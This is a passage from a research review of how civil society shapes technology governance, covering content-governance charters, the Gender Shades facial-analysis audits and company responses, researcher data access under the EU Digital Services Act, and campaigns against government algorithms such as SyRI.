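Palladino, Redeker and Celeste (2025), in *Civil society's role in constitutionalising global content governance*, studied 44 charters that deal with what platforms remove, keep or promote, taken from a database of 321 documents that begins in 1996. Three researchers recorded every principle in the charters and found more than 100. Merging synonyms and dropping rare items left 62.

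They then built two networks. The first links each charter to the principles it contains. In the second, two principles are linked if they occur in the same paragraph, and the link gets stronger each time this happens. If twelve paragraphs mention both transparency and the right to appeal, for instance, that link has a strength of 12. An algorithm then looked for groups of principles with many links among themselves and few to the rest. It found four:

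- human rights limits on restricting speech
- legality, including the principle that only courts or independent authorities should decide whether a post is illegal
- procedures for platforms, such as telling users why a post was removed and letting them appeal
- participation by users and outside oversight

The first network had no isolated parts, and Palladino and colleagues infer that no subgroup of charters proposed a radically different approach. This is weak evidence, because freedom of expression appears in 41 of the 44 charters and so connects those 41 whatever else they contain. The next most common principle, that restrictions must be necessary and proportionate, appears in 19, fewer than half. Transparency, the right to appeal and a general reference to human rights each appear in 18.

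The way the charters changed is better evidence of convergence. The earliest ones tended to treat free expression as nearly absolute and to free internet companies from all liability for what users post. Later charters allowed some limits, to prevent harassment for example, and 21 charters refer to a test under which a legitimate restriction must be set out in law, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. In the most recent phase, NGOs wrote detailed procedures for platforms, such as those in the Santa Clara Principles of 2018.

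The test for restrictions comes from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that governments adopted in 1966. Governments wrote this principle, and NGOs worked out how to apply it to companies, which the treaty does not directly bind. Palladino and colleagues call this work "translation", which is probably the most accurate term for what NGOs contributed here.

An earlier study by an overlapping team, *The Content Governance Dilemma* (Celeste, Palladino and colleagues, 2023), gives rough dates by grouping 40 charters into five-year periods from 1996 to 2020. Free expression was the main concern throughout. In the later years, the charters' drafters moved from asking states for legislation towards demanding rules from platforms directly. Facebook Research funded part of the project, and many of the charters are the same, so it does not independently confirm the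 2025 findings.

Some charters responded to governments. Celeste and colleagues note that German groups wrote a declaration on free expression in 2017 in response to the Network Enforcement Act, a bill that threatened platforms with heavy penalties for failing to remove illegal posts. John Perry Barlow's *Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996) followed the US Communications Decency Act, which restricted online speech. Who came first in such cases depends on how we define the issue. In Germany, the government acted first on illegal posts, and NGOs then objected that platforms would remove too much.

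Palladino and colleagues describe the charters as a first stage, which has no real effect until legislators, engineers and companies turn the principles into rules and routines. They say that the charters "might" feed into laws and company policies, and call civil society's efforts far from sufficient. As some signs of uptake, they note that the DSA requires platforms to explain removals and hear appeals, as many charters had asked, and that NGOs took part in the consultations. But they do not claim that the charters caused those provisions.

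Their other main example is circular because it treats the same document as evidence both of what NGOs demanded and of others accepting the demand. They point to 2023 guidelines on digital platforms from UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, which affirm similar principles, but those guidelines are among the 44 "civil society" charters in their sample. The sample also contains proposals by two political parties and the *Contract for the Web*, to which Google and Microsoft contributed.

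### The quarrel over digital constitutionalism

Several legal scholars think the field of digital constitutionalism claims too much. Yilma (2025), in *Reimagining digital constitutionalism*, sets out their objections and replies to them. Róisín Costello argues that a constitution needs structural limits on power, binding rules, clear and non-arbitrary enforcement, and respect for fundamental rights, and that companies' own rules meet only the last requirement. Jane Pereira and Clara Iglesias Keller object that scholars use the term "digital constitutionalism" in contradictory ways, and that it may lend legitimacy to the power of technology companies. Monika Zalnieriute argues that transparency and fair procedure are too weak without binding law.

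Yilma answers that the critics look mainly at companies, whereas civil society groups wrote more than two thirds of the digital bills of rights in one survey. Most of these texts are advocacy that aims to influence law and does not claim to have replaced it. Against Zalnieriute, Yilma points out that a UN working group has been trying since 2014 to draft a treaty binding companies to human rights and has not finished. Yilma argues that non-binding texts can lead to binding ones sooner, citing the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, which became a starting point for the EU AI Act.

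The reply deals with Costello's objection better than with Zalnieriute's. The EU appointed the group that wrote the 2019 guidelines, so they show an official body's soft law becoming hard law. Yilma says only that civil society input to the guidelines cannot be ruled out, and concedes that causal links between charters and laws are difficult to establish. Yilma co-wrote the 2023 study and helped found the network of researchers behind the database, so the concession comes from a supporter of the field. If the charters are advocacy, agreement among them is evidence of what NGOs want, but not of a norm that platforms and governments accept.

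### Cases where governments or academics moved first

France's data protection act of January 1978, which began as a bill in August 1976, restricted automated decisions 38 years before AlgorithmWatch existed. It barred courts from basing a judgement of someone's behaviour on automated processing, but prohibited other public and private decisions only if they rested solely on an automated profile. Kayser-Bril (2019), in *Automating Society 2019*, a report for AlgorithmWatch, describes the law more broadly, as an unconditional ban.

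The rule then passed into European law. The European Commission included a similar provision in its 1990 proposal for a data protection directive. Article 15 of the 1995 directive gave people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions had legal or similarly significant effects and evaluated things such as their creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016, succeeded it.

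Legislators carried this rule forward for four decades, mostly before any NGOs specialised in algorithms. But they acted under outside pressure. In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* exposed a French government plan to link its files on citizens, and the outcry led to the commission that prepared the law.

Being early did not make the rule effective. According to Kayser-Bril, a 2011 parliamentary review found that more than a quarter of French police databases lacked the required legal authorisation, and the state later legalised them. Mendoza and Bygrave (2017), in *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, judged Article 22 stronger on paper than Article 15 but doubted it would affect automated profiling much in practice. NGOs may have mattered more in getting people to use such rights than in first proposing them.

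None of this could appear in the collections of AI principles. Schiff and colleagues left out laws and anything published before 2016. AlgorithmWatch's inventory, one of the two main sources for the review of 200 guidelines, has nothing from before 2013. A law that a government passed in 1978 is therefore missing, which makes an NGO that published a manifesto in 2016 look like a pioneer.

Academics wrote early about the power of private companies online. In 1999 the legal scholar Brian Fitzgerald argued that those who write software shape what people can say and be in the digital world, and that the law should limit this power as it limits other forms of power. Paul Schiff Berman made a related case in 2000, drawing on the US Constitution. At about that time, the early charters still tended to give internet companies full immunity. Yilma traces a direct line from Fitzgerald to his doctoral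 student Nicolas Suzor, whose 2010 thesis introduced the term "digital constitutionalism". That line stays within universities, however, and it is not clear how many NGOs read either scholar. Together with Sparrow's 2007 article on killer robots and Diakopoulos's work on algorithmic accountability, these cases suggest that academics often described a problem before NGOs organised around it.

### A test that could show who came first

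Schiff and colleagues recorded publication dates and released their database, so a first attempt would need little new coding. For each of the 25 topics, a researcher could find the earliest document that covers it, even in passing, and note which sector published it.

Even if NGOs came first on 15 of the 25 topics, that lead could be due to chance. The average NGO document covers between 15 and 16 topics, so a single early one could account for the whole lead. NGOs wrote 32 of the 112 documents. If publication dates were random, the earliest document would be theirs 29% of the time, and a lead this large would occur by chance in roughly a quarter of cases. To allow for this, the researcher should shuffle the dates among the documents thousands of times, keep each document's topics the same, and count how often NGOs come first on at least as many topics as they actually did. If that happens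 in fewer than one shuffle in twenty, chance is an unlikely explanation.

The dates also need correcting. When a document had several versions, Schiff and colleagues kept only the latest, so a text that an NGO first published in 2016 and revised in 2019 is dated 2019. NGOs and governments also consulted more than companies did, which takes time, so their documents may have come out later even when they had the idea earlier. Using the date of the first public draft would be fairer. The search should go back to at least the 1970s, include laws, academic articles and press reports, and cover languages other than English. Universities should have their own category.

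The ideas traced should also be narrower. Nearly everybody has endorsed "transparency", but far fewer have demanded that a platform tell users which rule their post broke. If a specific demand like this appears in an NGO's charter, then in its submission to a consultation, and then in a law whose earlier draft lacked it, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. Citations are also evidence of influence. Schiff and colleagues mention that the Spanish and Maltese governments' 2019 AI strategies cite principles that NGOs developed, though "NGOs" here could again mean academics or professional bodies.

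To measure influence rather than who spoke first, the researcher would also need a comparison group. The sample should include ideas that no NGO promoted, as well as both modest NGO proposals and far-reaching ones, such as the "right to hack" that the free-expression NGO Article 19 put forward in 2017.

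## Audits of commercial systems, and what companies changed afterwards

Charters seldom have measurable results. Products are easier to study because an outsider can test one, give the company time to respond and repeat the test. An algorithm audit is a structured test of a system's outputs, often by people who cannot see its code. The best-known example is Gender Shades, an audit of facial analysis software that Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in February 2018.

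"Gender Shades", an MIT study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, counts as civil society work only if universities are part of civil society. Gebru had joined Microsoft Research, and Microsoft's product was one of the three they tested. Earlier researchers had tested facial recognition for gender bias and racial bias separately, but Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the two together and named the products.

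### How Gender Shades worked

The audit tested only whether software could correctly label a photographed face as male or female, not whether it could identify the person. IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++) each offered this as an online service that developers could build into their own apps. Buolamwini and Gebru used the services as a developer would, so they didn't need the companies' code or help.

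The test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, contains photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Of these members, 44.6% are women and 46.4% have darker skin, based on a dermatologist's ratings on a standard six-point scale. Other face datasets of the time had as few as 22.5% women or 5.4% darker-skinned people.

The mix of people in a test set matters because a low average error can hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose a program mislabels 35% of darker-skinned women and 0.5% of everyone else. Its overall error is 1.4% if darker-skinned women make up 2.5% of the test set, and 7.4% if they make up 20%.

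Buolamwini and Gebru therefore calculated separate error rates for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. Their main measure of bias was the gap between the highest and lowest error rates. In May 2017 all three services did worst on darker-skinned women, and IBM's gap was 34.4 percentage points. The audit did not count failures to detect a face as errors, so it would have missed the fault that led Buolamwini to found the Algorithmic Justice League.

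The auditors told the companies about their results before publishing, much as computer security researchers who find a flaw warn the vendor privately and allow time for a fix. On 19 December 2017 they sent the three companies a version of the paper that named no company. On 9 February 2018 a *New York Times* article named all three, and the auditors presented the paper at a conference on 24 February. Naming several competitors at once adds pressure, because a company that does nothing looks worse once a rival has fixed its product.

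*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on 21 August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. It also covered two companies that Gender Shades had left out, Amazon and the small firm Kairos.

| Company | Gap in May 2017 (points) | Gap in August 2018 (points) | Overall error in May 2017 | Overall error in August 2018 | Days to new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
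| IBM | 34.4 | 16.71 | 12.1% | 4.4% | 66 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.52 | 6.2% | 0.5% | 189 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 | 9.9% | 1.6% | 190 |
| Amazon | no test | 31.37 | no test | 8.66% | n/a |
| Kairos | no test | 22.5 | no test | 6.60% | n/a |

At the three original companies, error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by at most 0.3 points for lighter-skinned men.

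IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, compared with 16.97% in the re-test. IBM counted only answers to which the service gave a confidence score above 99%, while the re-test counted every answer. IBM's figure is therefore relevant only to developers who discard less certain answers.

### Did the public naming cause the improvement?

Gender Shades probably helped. IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their new versions, and the companies it had not named still had large gaps in August 2018.

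As an experiment, though, the comparison is incomplete. Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so it is unknown whether they improved. Amazon's gap might have been 32 points then and barely changed over the next fifteen months, or it might have been 50 points and shrunk by more than IBM's did, with no audit to prompt it.

The companies did not fall into the two groups at random. Buolamwini and Gebru picked the companies in Gender Shades partly for their market share. The re-test added Amazon because it was promoting facial recognition to police forces, and Kairos because it had already responded publicly to Gender Shades, in an article by its chief executive. Kairos is therefore a poor example of a company unaffected by the audit.

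Darker-skinned women gained most, but general progress in the technology would also have helped them most. In 2017 the services mislabelled fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men, which left almost no room for improvement in that group.

IBM's speed raises another doubt. The 66 days appear to run from the private notice in December, which would put the release on 23 February 2018, the day before the conference. Two months is a short time to gather new photographs and retrain, test and release a system, so IBM may well have started earlier. In that case, the audit hurried the work along or changed its priorities.

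Amazon's later results are better evidence. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested its system again in October 2019, after the results of the re-test had become public, using 1,600 photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four subgroups. Amazon's gap in gender classification had fallen from 31.37 points to 0.5, equivalent to two photographs out of 400. Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered, had a gap of 19.1 points on the same photographs, so they were not simply easier. Different photographs could explain some of Amazon's improvement, but probably not most of it. Public audits therefore likely caused a good part of the improvement, though nobody can say how much.

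### What the companies fixed and what they left alone

The October 2019 test also covered guessing a person's age, naming celebrities, spotting smiles and detecting faces. The gaps between the best and worst subgroups, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Company | Gender | Age | Name | Smile | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 | 29.47 | 3.90 | 8.02 | 4.25 |
| Amazon | 0.50 | 29.10 | 6.71 | 9.75 | 0.75 |
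| Clarifai | 19.10 | 11.21 | 10.50 | 3.00 | 0.50 |

Microsoft and Amazon had almost no gap on gender, which outsiders had audited, but very large gaps on age, which outsiders had not audited. Raji and colleagues suggest that outside audits may encourage companies to fix only the tasks under audit. The figures fit this explanation, but all three companies did worst on age even though any answer within eight years counted as correct, so some of the gap may come from the difficulty of the task rather than neglect. A program that is nearly useless for everybody will also have a small gap. Clarifai's gap on smiles was 3 points, but it was right only 56% of the time.

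To address the failings that the audit had exposed, IBM built a dataset called Diversity in Faces from photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr under open licences. Neither the uploaders nor the people in the photographs had agreed to this use. Raji and colleagues also ask whether anybody should be perfecting a tool that sorts people into male and female, since it excludes some people however accurate it becomes. Faulty facial analysis had locked transgender Uber drivers out of their accounts, a problem that an audit of binary gender and skin type would not find.

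Gender Shades is also unusual in having had a visible effect. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and reviewed audits by journalists, NGOs, regulators, law firms and consultancies. They found that only some led to changes such as a recall, a redesign or new regulation, and describe such effects as "fairly uncommon". Their academic sample comes from computing conferences and omits journals such as *Science*, so it may miss some influential work. Still, a reader who knows only Gender Shades is judging audits by a successful case, and will expect too much of the next one.

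Some successful audits had no NGO behind them. On 18 September 2020 Colin Madland, a PhD student, noticed that Twitter's automatic cropping of a photograph kept showing Madland's face and cutting out a Black colleague's. Other users ran their own tests. Some posted tall images with Barack Obama at one end and the white senator Mitch McConnell at the other, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Twitter apologised within two weeks and removed the cropping algorithm in May 2021.

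Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, studied this and three similar episodes through 17,984 tweets. At least three of the four led to some change. Short tweets that spread the story or expressed anger seemed more important than careful testing in getting a response. Writing a tweet takes as little effort as signing the petitions that Olson treated as an exception. But Li and colleagues chose cases that had attracted a lot of attention, and nobody knows how many similar complaints got no reply.

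### Facial recognition after Gender Shades

Gender Shades tested software that labels faces, but civil liberties groups worry most about software that identifies people by comparing their faces with a database. In July 2018 the ACLU tested Amazon's Rekognition by comparing photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 members. About 39% of those members were people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress.

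Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80%, whereas Amazon advised police to use 95%. The same dispute arose over IBM's 99% threshold. A police force that followed Amazon's advice would have had fewer false matches than the ACLU did, but one that kept the default could expect similar results.

In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) confirmed that the problem was general. It tested how well 189 algorithms could tell whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

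In May 2019 San Francisco became the first US city to ban its own agencies, including the police, from using facial recognition. Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, followed within months. NGOs played a clearer part in these bans than in the product fixes. The ACLU had been running a national campaign since 2016 to give city councils control over police surveillance technology, so it had a proposal and local allies ready when the bias findings appeared.

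The large companies restricted or ended their facial recognition sales in June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. IBM left the market, Amazon stopped police use of Rekognition for a year (and later extended this indefinitely), and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until a federal law regulated it. The audit findings had been public for more than two years, so the protests were the more likely trigger. But the audits help to explain why the companies chose to restrict this product. Amazon shareholders had cited Gender Shades when they asked the company to stop selling to police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, had cited it in letters to federal agencies.

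All three were well-known brands, as the theory of private politics would predict. Specialist suppliers such as NEC and Clearview AI made no similar promise and kept selling to police, which limited the effect of the moratoria from the start.

Several of these gains have since weakened:

- IBM won a contract in 2023 to build a biometric matching platform, including facial matching, for the British government.
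- New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022.
- San Francisco's police asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them, the *Washington Post* found in 2024.
- US immigration officers were scanning people's faces with a phone app by mid-2025.

Five years after Microsoft's promise, Congress had still not passed the law the company was waiting for. The EU AI Act restricts live biometric identification by police.

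An audit can end up helping the technology it criticised, as Virginia's reversal on facial recognition shows. In 2021 the state barred local police from using the technology without specific approval from the legislature. In 2022 it replaced that rule with a law that lets them use any system that meets a minimum accuracy score in NIST's tests and whose accuracy varies little between demographic groups. Raji and colleagues had warned in 2020 against bills that treated audit results as a certificate of safety. Campaigners who argue that a system is biased may win a ban, but their case weakens once the vendor fixes the bias, even though greater accuracy does not address their objections to surveillance itself.

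### How platforms shut auditors out

Gender Shades needed only the access that the companies gave any developer. A social media feed is harder to audit because each user sees a different one, so the auditor needs many real users to share what they see. The platform can stop the audit by invoking its terms of service.

Facebook objected that AlgorithmWatch's Instagram project broke its terms, which prohibited collecting data "using automated means" and which Facebook could change at 30 days' notice. It also argued that the project broke EU privacy law, because the volunteers' feeds contained pictures by people who had never agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch answered that its server deleted those people's data on arrival, and that anyone could check this in the published code. It ended the project on 13 July 2021 because it could not risk a lawsuit against a company worth a trillion dollars,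 and it deleted the data it held. Facebook told the Daily Caller News Foundation, "We did not threaten to sue them."

NYU's Ad Observatory, which studied political advertisements on Facebook, lasted longer. Shortly before the 2020 US election, Facebook sent the project's researchers a letter demanding that they stop. They carried on, and on 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts and cut off their access to its data tools, according to Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Disables Accounts Tied to NYU Research Project* (2021). Laura Edelson, who led the project, said this happened hours after the team told Facebook that they were studying disinformation about the attack on the US Capitol. The earlier letter shows that Facebook had wanted to end the project for at least nine months, though the timing looks suspicious. More than two dozen other researchers and journalists who relied on the project's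 data also lost access, according to Flux (2021).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, rejected Facebook's claim that it had acted in line with its privacy settlement with the agency. In *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Levine (2021), the acting head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, pointed out that the settlement did not bar exceptions for good-faith research, which Facebook had by then conceded. But Levine added that it was not the FTC's role to settle disputes between Facebook and third parties, so the agency sympathized with the researchers but offered them no remedy.

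Platforms can also withdraw the tools they offer to researchers. Journalists used CrowdTangle, which Facebook owned, to see which posts were spreading. AlgorithmWatch's *Facebook's gutting of CrowdTangle* describes an early cutback, and the company closed the tool altogether in August 2024. The data that platforms provide can also be faulty, and auditors who have no other source cannot check it independently. In December 2019, days before a general election, almost half of the British advertisements in Facebook's public library disappeared.

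### The legal answer in the EU

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a right to data from the largest platforms and search engines, those that reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator, distinguishes two routes:

- Under Article 40(12), researchers apply directly to the platform for data that is already public, such as a searchable collection of public posts. This route is expressly open to researchers at non-profit bodies.
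- Under Article 40(4) to (11), a national regulator vets the researchers and then requires the platform to give them internal data. They must study systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health, and commit to publishing their results free of charge.

An NGO that wants to study ranking would usually need the vetted route, because a collection of public Instagram posts doesn't show the order in which each user saw them. AlgorithmWatch's volunteers recorded that order.

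Enforcement so far has come through the public-data route. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover or accept binding promises instead (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had breached their duty to give researchers access to public data, which brought the number of platforms with such findings to four (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to SCL's summary of the findings, researchers faced burdensome procedures and often received partial or unreliable data (*European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

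In December 2025 the Commission fined X partly for breaching the same duty, and also for misleading verification badges and a poor advertising archive. X's terms forbade researchers to collect public data automatically, as Facebook's had in AlgorithmWatch's case. In July 2026 the Commission accepted a plan under which X will drop that ban for eligible researchers, give them free access and process their applications faster. The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient a month earlier, mainly because of its audit measures, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan. It is also trying to overturn the fine, with support from the US government, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

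The X case is the clearest sign that Article 40 can change what a platform does. Researchers would have a right to the kind of data access that AlgorithmWatch had to give up on a different platform in 2021. But the promised change has not happened yet, and X could win in court. As Peers points out, it is also unsettled whether researchers can sue a platform that refuses them access, so for now they depend largely on regulators.

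The vetted route has moved more slowly. The Commission did not publish the detailed rules until July 2025, and they came into force that October. By 19 May 2026 national regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Much of the work falls on the Irish regulator because most of the platforms have their European base in Ireland. Some time after February 2026, the law firm Matheson wrote in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* that the Irish regulator had not yet used its power to demand data, and mentioned a report that it had rejected one application.

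Researchers are still dissatisfied. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) found that significant legal, technical and organisational barriers remained even after the detailed rules were in place. Some of the difficulty may come from the usual slowness of a new procedure. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of services under the strictest DSA rules, so researchers will be able to use the same two routes to study a chatbot.

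## Government algorithms that were cancelled: case collections and court rulings

Buolamwini and Gebru could test facial analysis software because its makers sold access to any developer. Outsiders cannot test a program that a welfare office uses to choose whom to investigate, and often do not know it exists. Most evidence about government systems therefore emerges only after someone objects. Two research teams have collected such cases. Court records are scarcer but often include an official statement of why a system had to stop, which most of the collected cases lack.

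### Sixty-one systems that public bodies dropped

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, looked for automated decision systems that governments had paused or cancelled. These systems are software that assists or replaces a human decision-maker. The team, from Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab, worked with the charity Carnegie UK. During 2020 they searched news stories and official documents, and asked researchers and civil society groups for examples from their own countries. They found 61 systems: 33 in North America, 21 in Europe (including 10 in the UK) and 7 in Australia and New Zealand. They then studied 12 cases in depth, four each in fraud detection, child welfare and policing, and interviewed 23 people.

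For each of the 61 systems, they recorded every factor that contributed to the decision, so a system can appear in several rows of the table. The systems average 2.4 factors each.

| Factor in the decision | Systems | Share of the 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency doubted the system's effectiveness | 31 | 51% |
| Civil society criticism or protest | 26 | 43% |
| Critical media investigation | 24 | 39% |
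| Legal action | 19 | 31% |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 | 21% |
| Critical review by a public body | 12 | 20% |
| Intervention by politicians | 8 | 13% |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 | 10% |
| Supplier withdrew the system | 3 | 5% |
| Other | 5 | 8% |

In 35 of the 61 cases, the team did not record civil society criticism as a factor, so public bodies evidently often drop algorithms without a campaign against them. The German state of Baden-Württemberg, for example, invited outside experts to evaluate PRECOBS, a predictive policing program it was testing, and decided against it partly because of their findings.

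The ranking depends on what officials were willing to admit, though. An agency can more easily say that a program didn't work than that its critics were right about discrimination, so the first row may be too high. The second row may also be too high, since a group can publish a critical report that nobody in the agency reads.

Nine of the 19 cases counted as legal action are votes by city councils, mostly the facial recognition bans that followed Gender Shades. The other ten, 16% of the collection, are lawsuits and formal complaints. People who had been harmed brought many of these as class actions, in which one case covers everyone in the same position. Unions and civil liberties groups brought others, and in one case a state sued its supplier, IBM.

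Agencies had put 31 of the 61 systems into regular use before dropping them. Critical media coverage played a part in 17 of those cases (55%). If Redden and colleagues counted coverage the same way throughout, it played a part in only 7 of the other 30 (23%). Outside pressure thus seems to matter more once a system is running, plausibly because an agency can end a pilot without finding new staff or a new procedure. But journalists are also less likely to hear about a pilot, which may explain some of the difference.

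None of these percentages measures the influence of campaigners, because the collection includes only systems that governments stopped. Civil society groups criticised 43% of those systems, but judging whether criticism is linked to cancellation would require comparing that figure with the share they criticised among systems still running. Nobody can work out that share, since most governments do not publish a list of the algorithms they use. Redden and colleagues recommend public registers so that people can find out which algorithms affect them, and registers would also make this comparison possible.

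The way the team found its cases probably inflates the role of civil society further, because campaigners remember the systems they fought and can bring them to researchers' attention. The people the team thanks for their help include a lawyer from the Dutch project that litigated against the welfare-fraud system SyRI, and members of a Los Angeles group that opposed predictive policing. A system that an official switched off after a contract dispute has no such advocate.

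### Forty campaigns, including the failures

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 governmental and commercial algorithms that critics wanted abandoned. By early 2024 their owners had abandoned 24 of them, and the other 16 were still in use. The collection includes failed campaigns because it started from campaigns instead of cancellations.

That 60% is not a success rate, because Johnson and colleagues chose cases that offered variety and had enough public documentation to reconstruct a timeline, which excludes campaigns that nobody reported. They also counted a product as abandoned if a single customer dropped it. PredPol, which predicts where crime will occur, is among the 24 although dozens of American cities kept their contracts. Together with the 61 cancelled systems, the collection still supports the modest conclusion that governments drop some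 algorithms without a campaign and that many campaigns fail to get an algorithm dropped.

Johnson and colleagues divide a campaign into six phases, which may overlap or repeat. A predictive policing trial in Pittsburgh went through them as follows:

1. Discovery. The city began the trial in February 2017 with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, and did not tell the public. Residents could learn of it only in October 2018, when the researchers published an evaluation.
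2. Diagnosis. Students at the same university filed public-records requests, which showed that nobody had meaningfully consulted the communities the software was used to police.
3. Dissemination. In June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder, the students formed the Coalition Against Predictive Policing, held online teach-ins and collected about 3,600 signatures.
4. Dialogue. The city replied that the pilot had ended.
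5. Decision. In September 2020 the city council voted to ban predictive policing permanently.
6. Death. This phase covers what happens afterwards, such as whether anyone reopens past decisions or pays compensation. In Pittsburgh it coincided with the council's vote.

The ban came 43 months after the pilot began, and the public did not know about the pilot for the first 20. Students organised the opposition, so the case is an example of civil society pressure but not of NGO pressure in the narrow sense. Their effect is also less clear than the order of events suggests. The city said the pilot had already ended, so the campaign's clearest result is a ban on future use. The protests over Floyd's murder, which also came before the companies' retreat from facial recognition, may have contributed more to the ban than the petition did.

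Jordan's Takaful programme survived criticism from a much better-resourced organisation, the international NGO Human Rights Watch. The government launched Takaful in May 2019, with World Bank funding, to pay cash to poor families, and an algorithm with 57 indicators decides who qualifies. Human Rights Watch began interviewing residents in October 2021 and published its findings in June 2023, and large media outlets then covered them. Takaful was still running when Johnson and colleagues wrote. Officials had made one change by then. They told Human Rights Watch in October 2022 that the algorithm no longer set the size of each payment, because people had complained that the amounts were arbitrary and confusing. The change came at least eight months before the report, so publicity from the report cannot have caused it, although the NGO's questions might have helped.

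By comparing quick abandonments with slow ones and with failures, Johnson and colleagues arrived at seven factors:

- Whether people use the system or are subjected to it. Owners dropped consumer products faster. An American eating disorder charity shut down its chatbot two days after an activist posted screenshots of it giving dieting advice.
- How much else depends on it. A chatbot can simply go offline, whereas an office that stops using a benefits formula needs another way to decide claims.
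- Public notice. Missouri published its planned formula for home care in advance, and legal aid groups, researchers and nurses estimated its effect on 1,200 patients.
- Access for auditors. When Spain's interior ministry refused an audit of its software for assessing domestic violence risk, a non-profit had to reconstruct its effects from telephone interviews with women.
- Visible criticism. Oregon decided to drop a child-welfare screening tool two weeks after an Associated Press investigation, and after a senator had contacted the agency.
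- The legal environment. A new ban takes less time and money than a lawsuit under an older law.
- The owner's stated purpose. A company that openly promises landlords higher rents, for instance, gives critics something to attack.

Most of these factors favoured the Pittsburgh students. No family's income depended on the trial, state law gave them access to records, and the council could vote on a ban. In Jordan, officials refused to disclose the indicators, and switching off the algorithm without a replacement would have interrupted payments to the people it was meant to help. The factors are better treated as hypotheses, because they come from 40 hand-picked cases without a statistical test and tend to occur together. Owners may also be quickest to give up the systems that matter least to them, so a quick victory may partly reflect how little the owner had at stake.

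Abandoning an algorithm seldom repaired the harm it had done. Johnson and colleagues found that in most cases where an algorithm had been in use, its owner left past decisions unchanged. As far as they could tell, no employer re-examined rejected job applications and no agency reopened closed child-welfare cases. Britain's exam boards were an exception, withdrawing grades that an algorithm had adjusted in 2020 and using teachers' assessments instead. Suppliers could also continue to operate elsewhere. PredPol changed its name to Geolitica soon after the Los Angeles police dropped it, and in 2023 another police technology company, SoundThinking, bought some of its intellectual property.

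### Four disputes that reached the courts

Most owners who gave up an algorithm did so by choice, and few publicly explained why. But a lawsuit forces a government to defend its system in writing, and if the case goes to judgment, the judge has to state the grounds for the ruling.

System Risk Indication (SyRI) was a Dutch government program for detecting fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. Municipalities and national agencies could ask the social affairs ministry to run it on a neighbourhood. A separate body combined their files and replaced names with codes. A risk model then searched the combined data for suspicious patterns, and the ministry passed on reports about people it considered worth investigating. In 2014 the Council of State, which advises the government on draft legislation, warned that hardly any personal data fell outside the scheme.

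A coalition that included the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, privacy groups and a national council of benefit clients sued over SyRI in 2018, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but objected that the state had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so neither the court nor the people concerned could check how it worked or whether it discriminated. They declared the provisions non-binding, and the government did not appeal.

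This is strong evidence that NGOs ended SyRI, since the ministry defended it until the ruling and stopped afterwards. But the system was already weak. Rotterdam's mayor had withdrawn from a SyRI project in 2019, after protests by residents and the union. The judges did not find that SyRI had wrongly accused anybody, and they awarded no damages. Johnson and colleagues mention payments of €30,000 to Dutch families in connection with an algorithm, but that money went to parents the tax authority had wrongly pursued over childcare benefits, in a separate scandal. Nothing replaced SyRI directly, but in 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a broader law on data-sharing between agencies, which critics call "Super SyRI".

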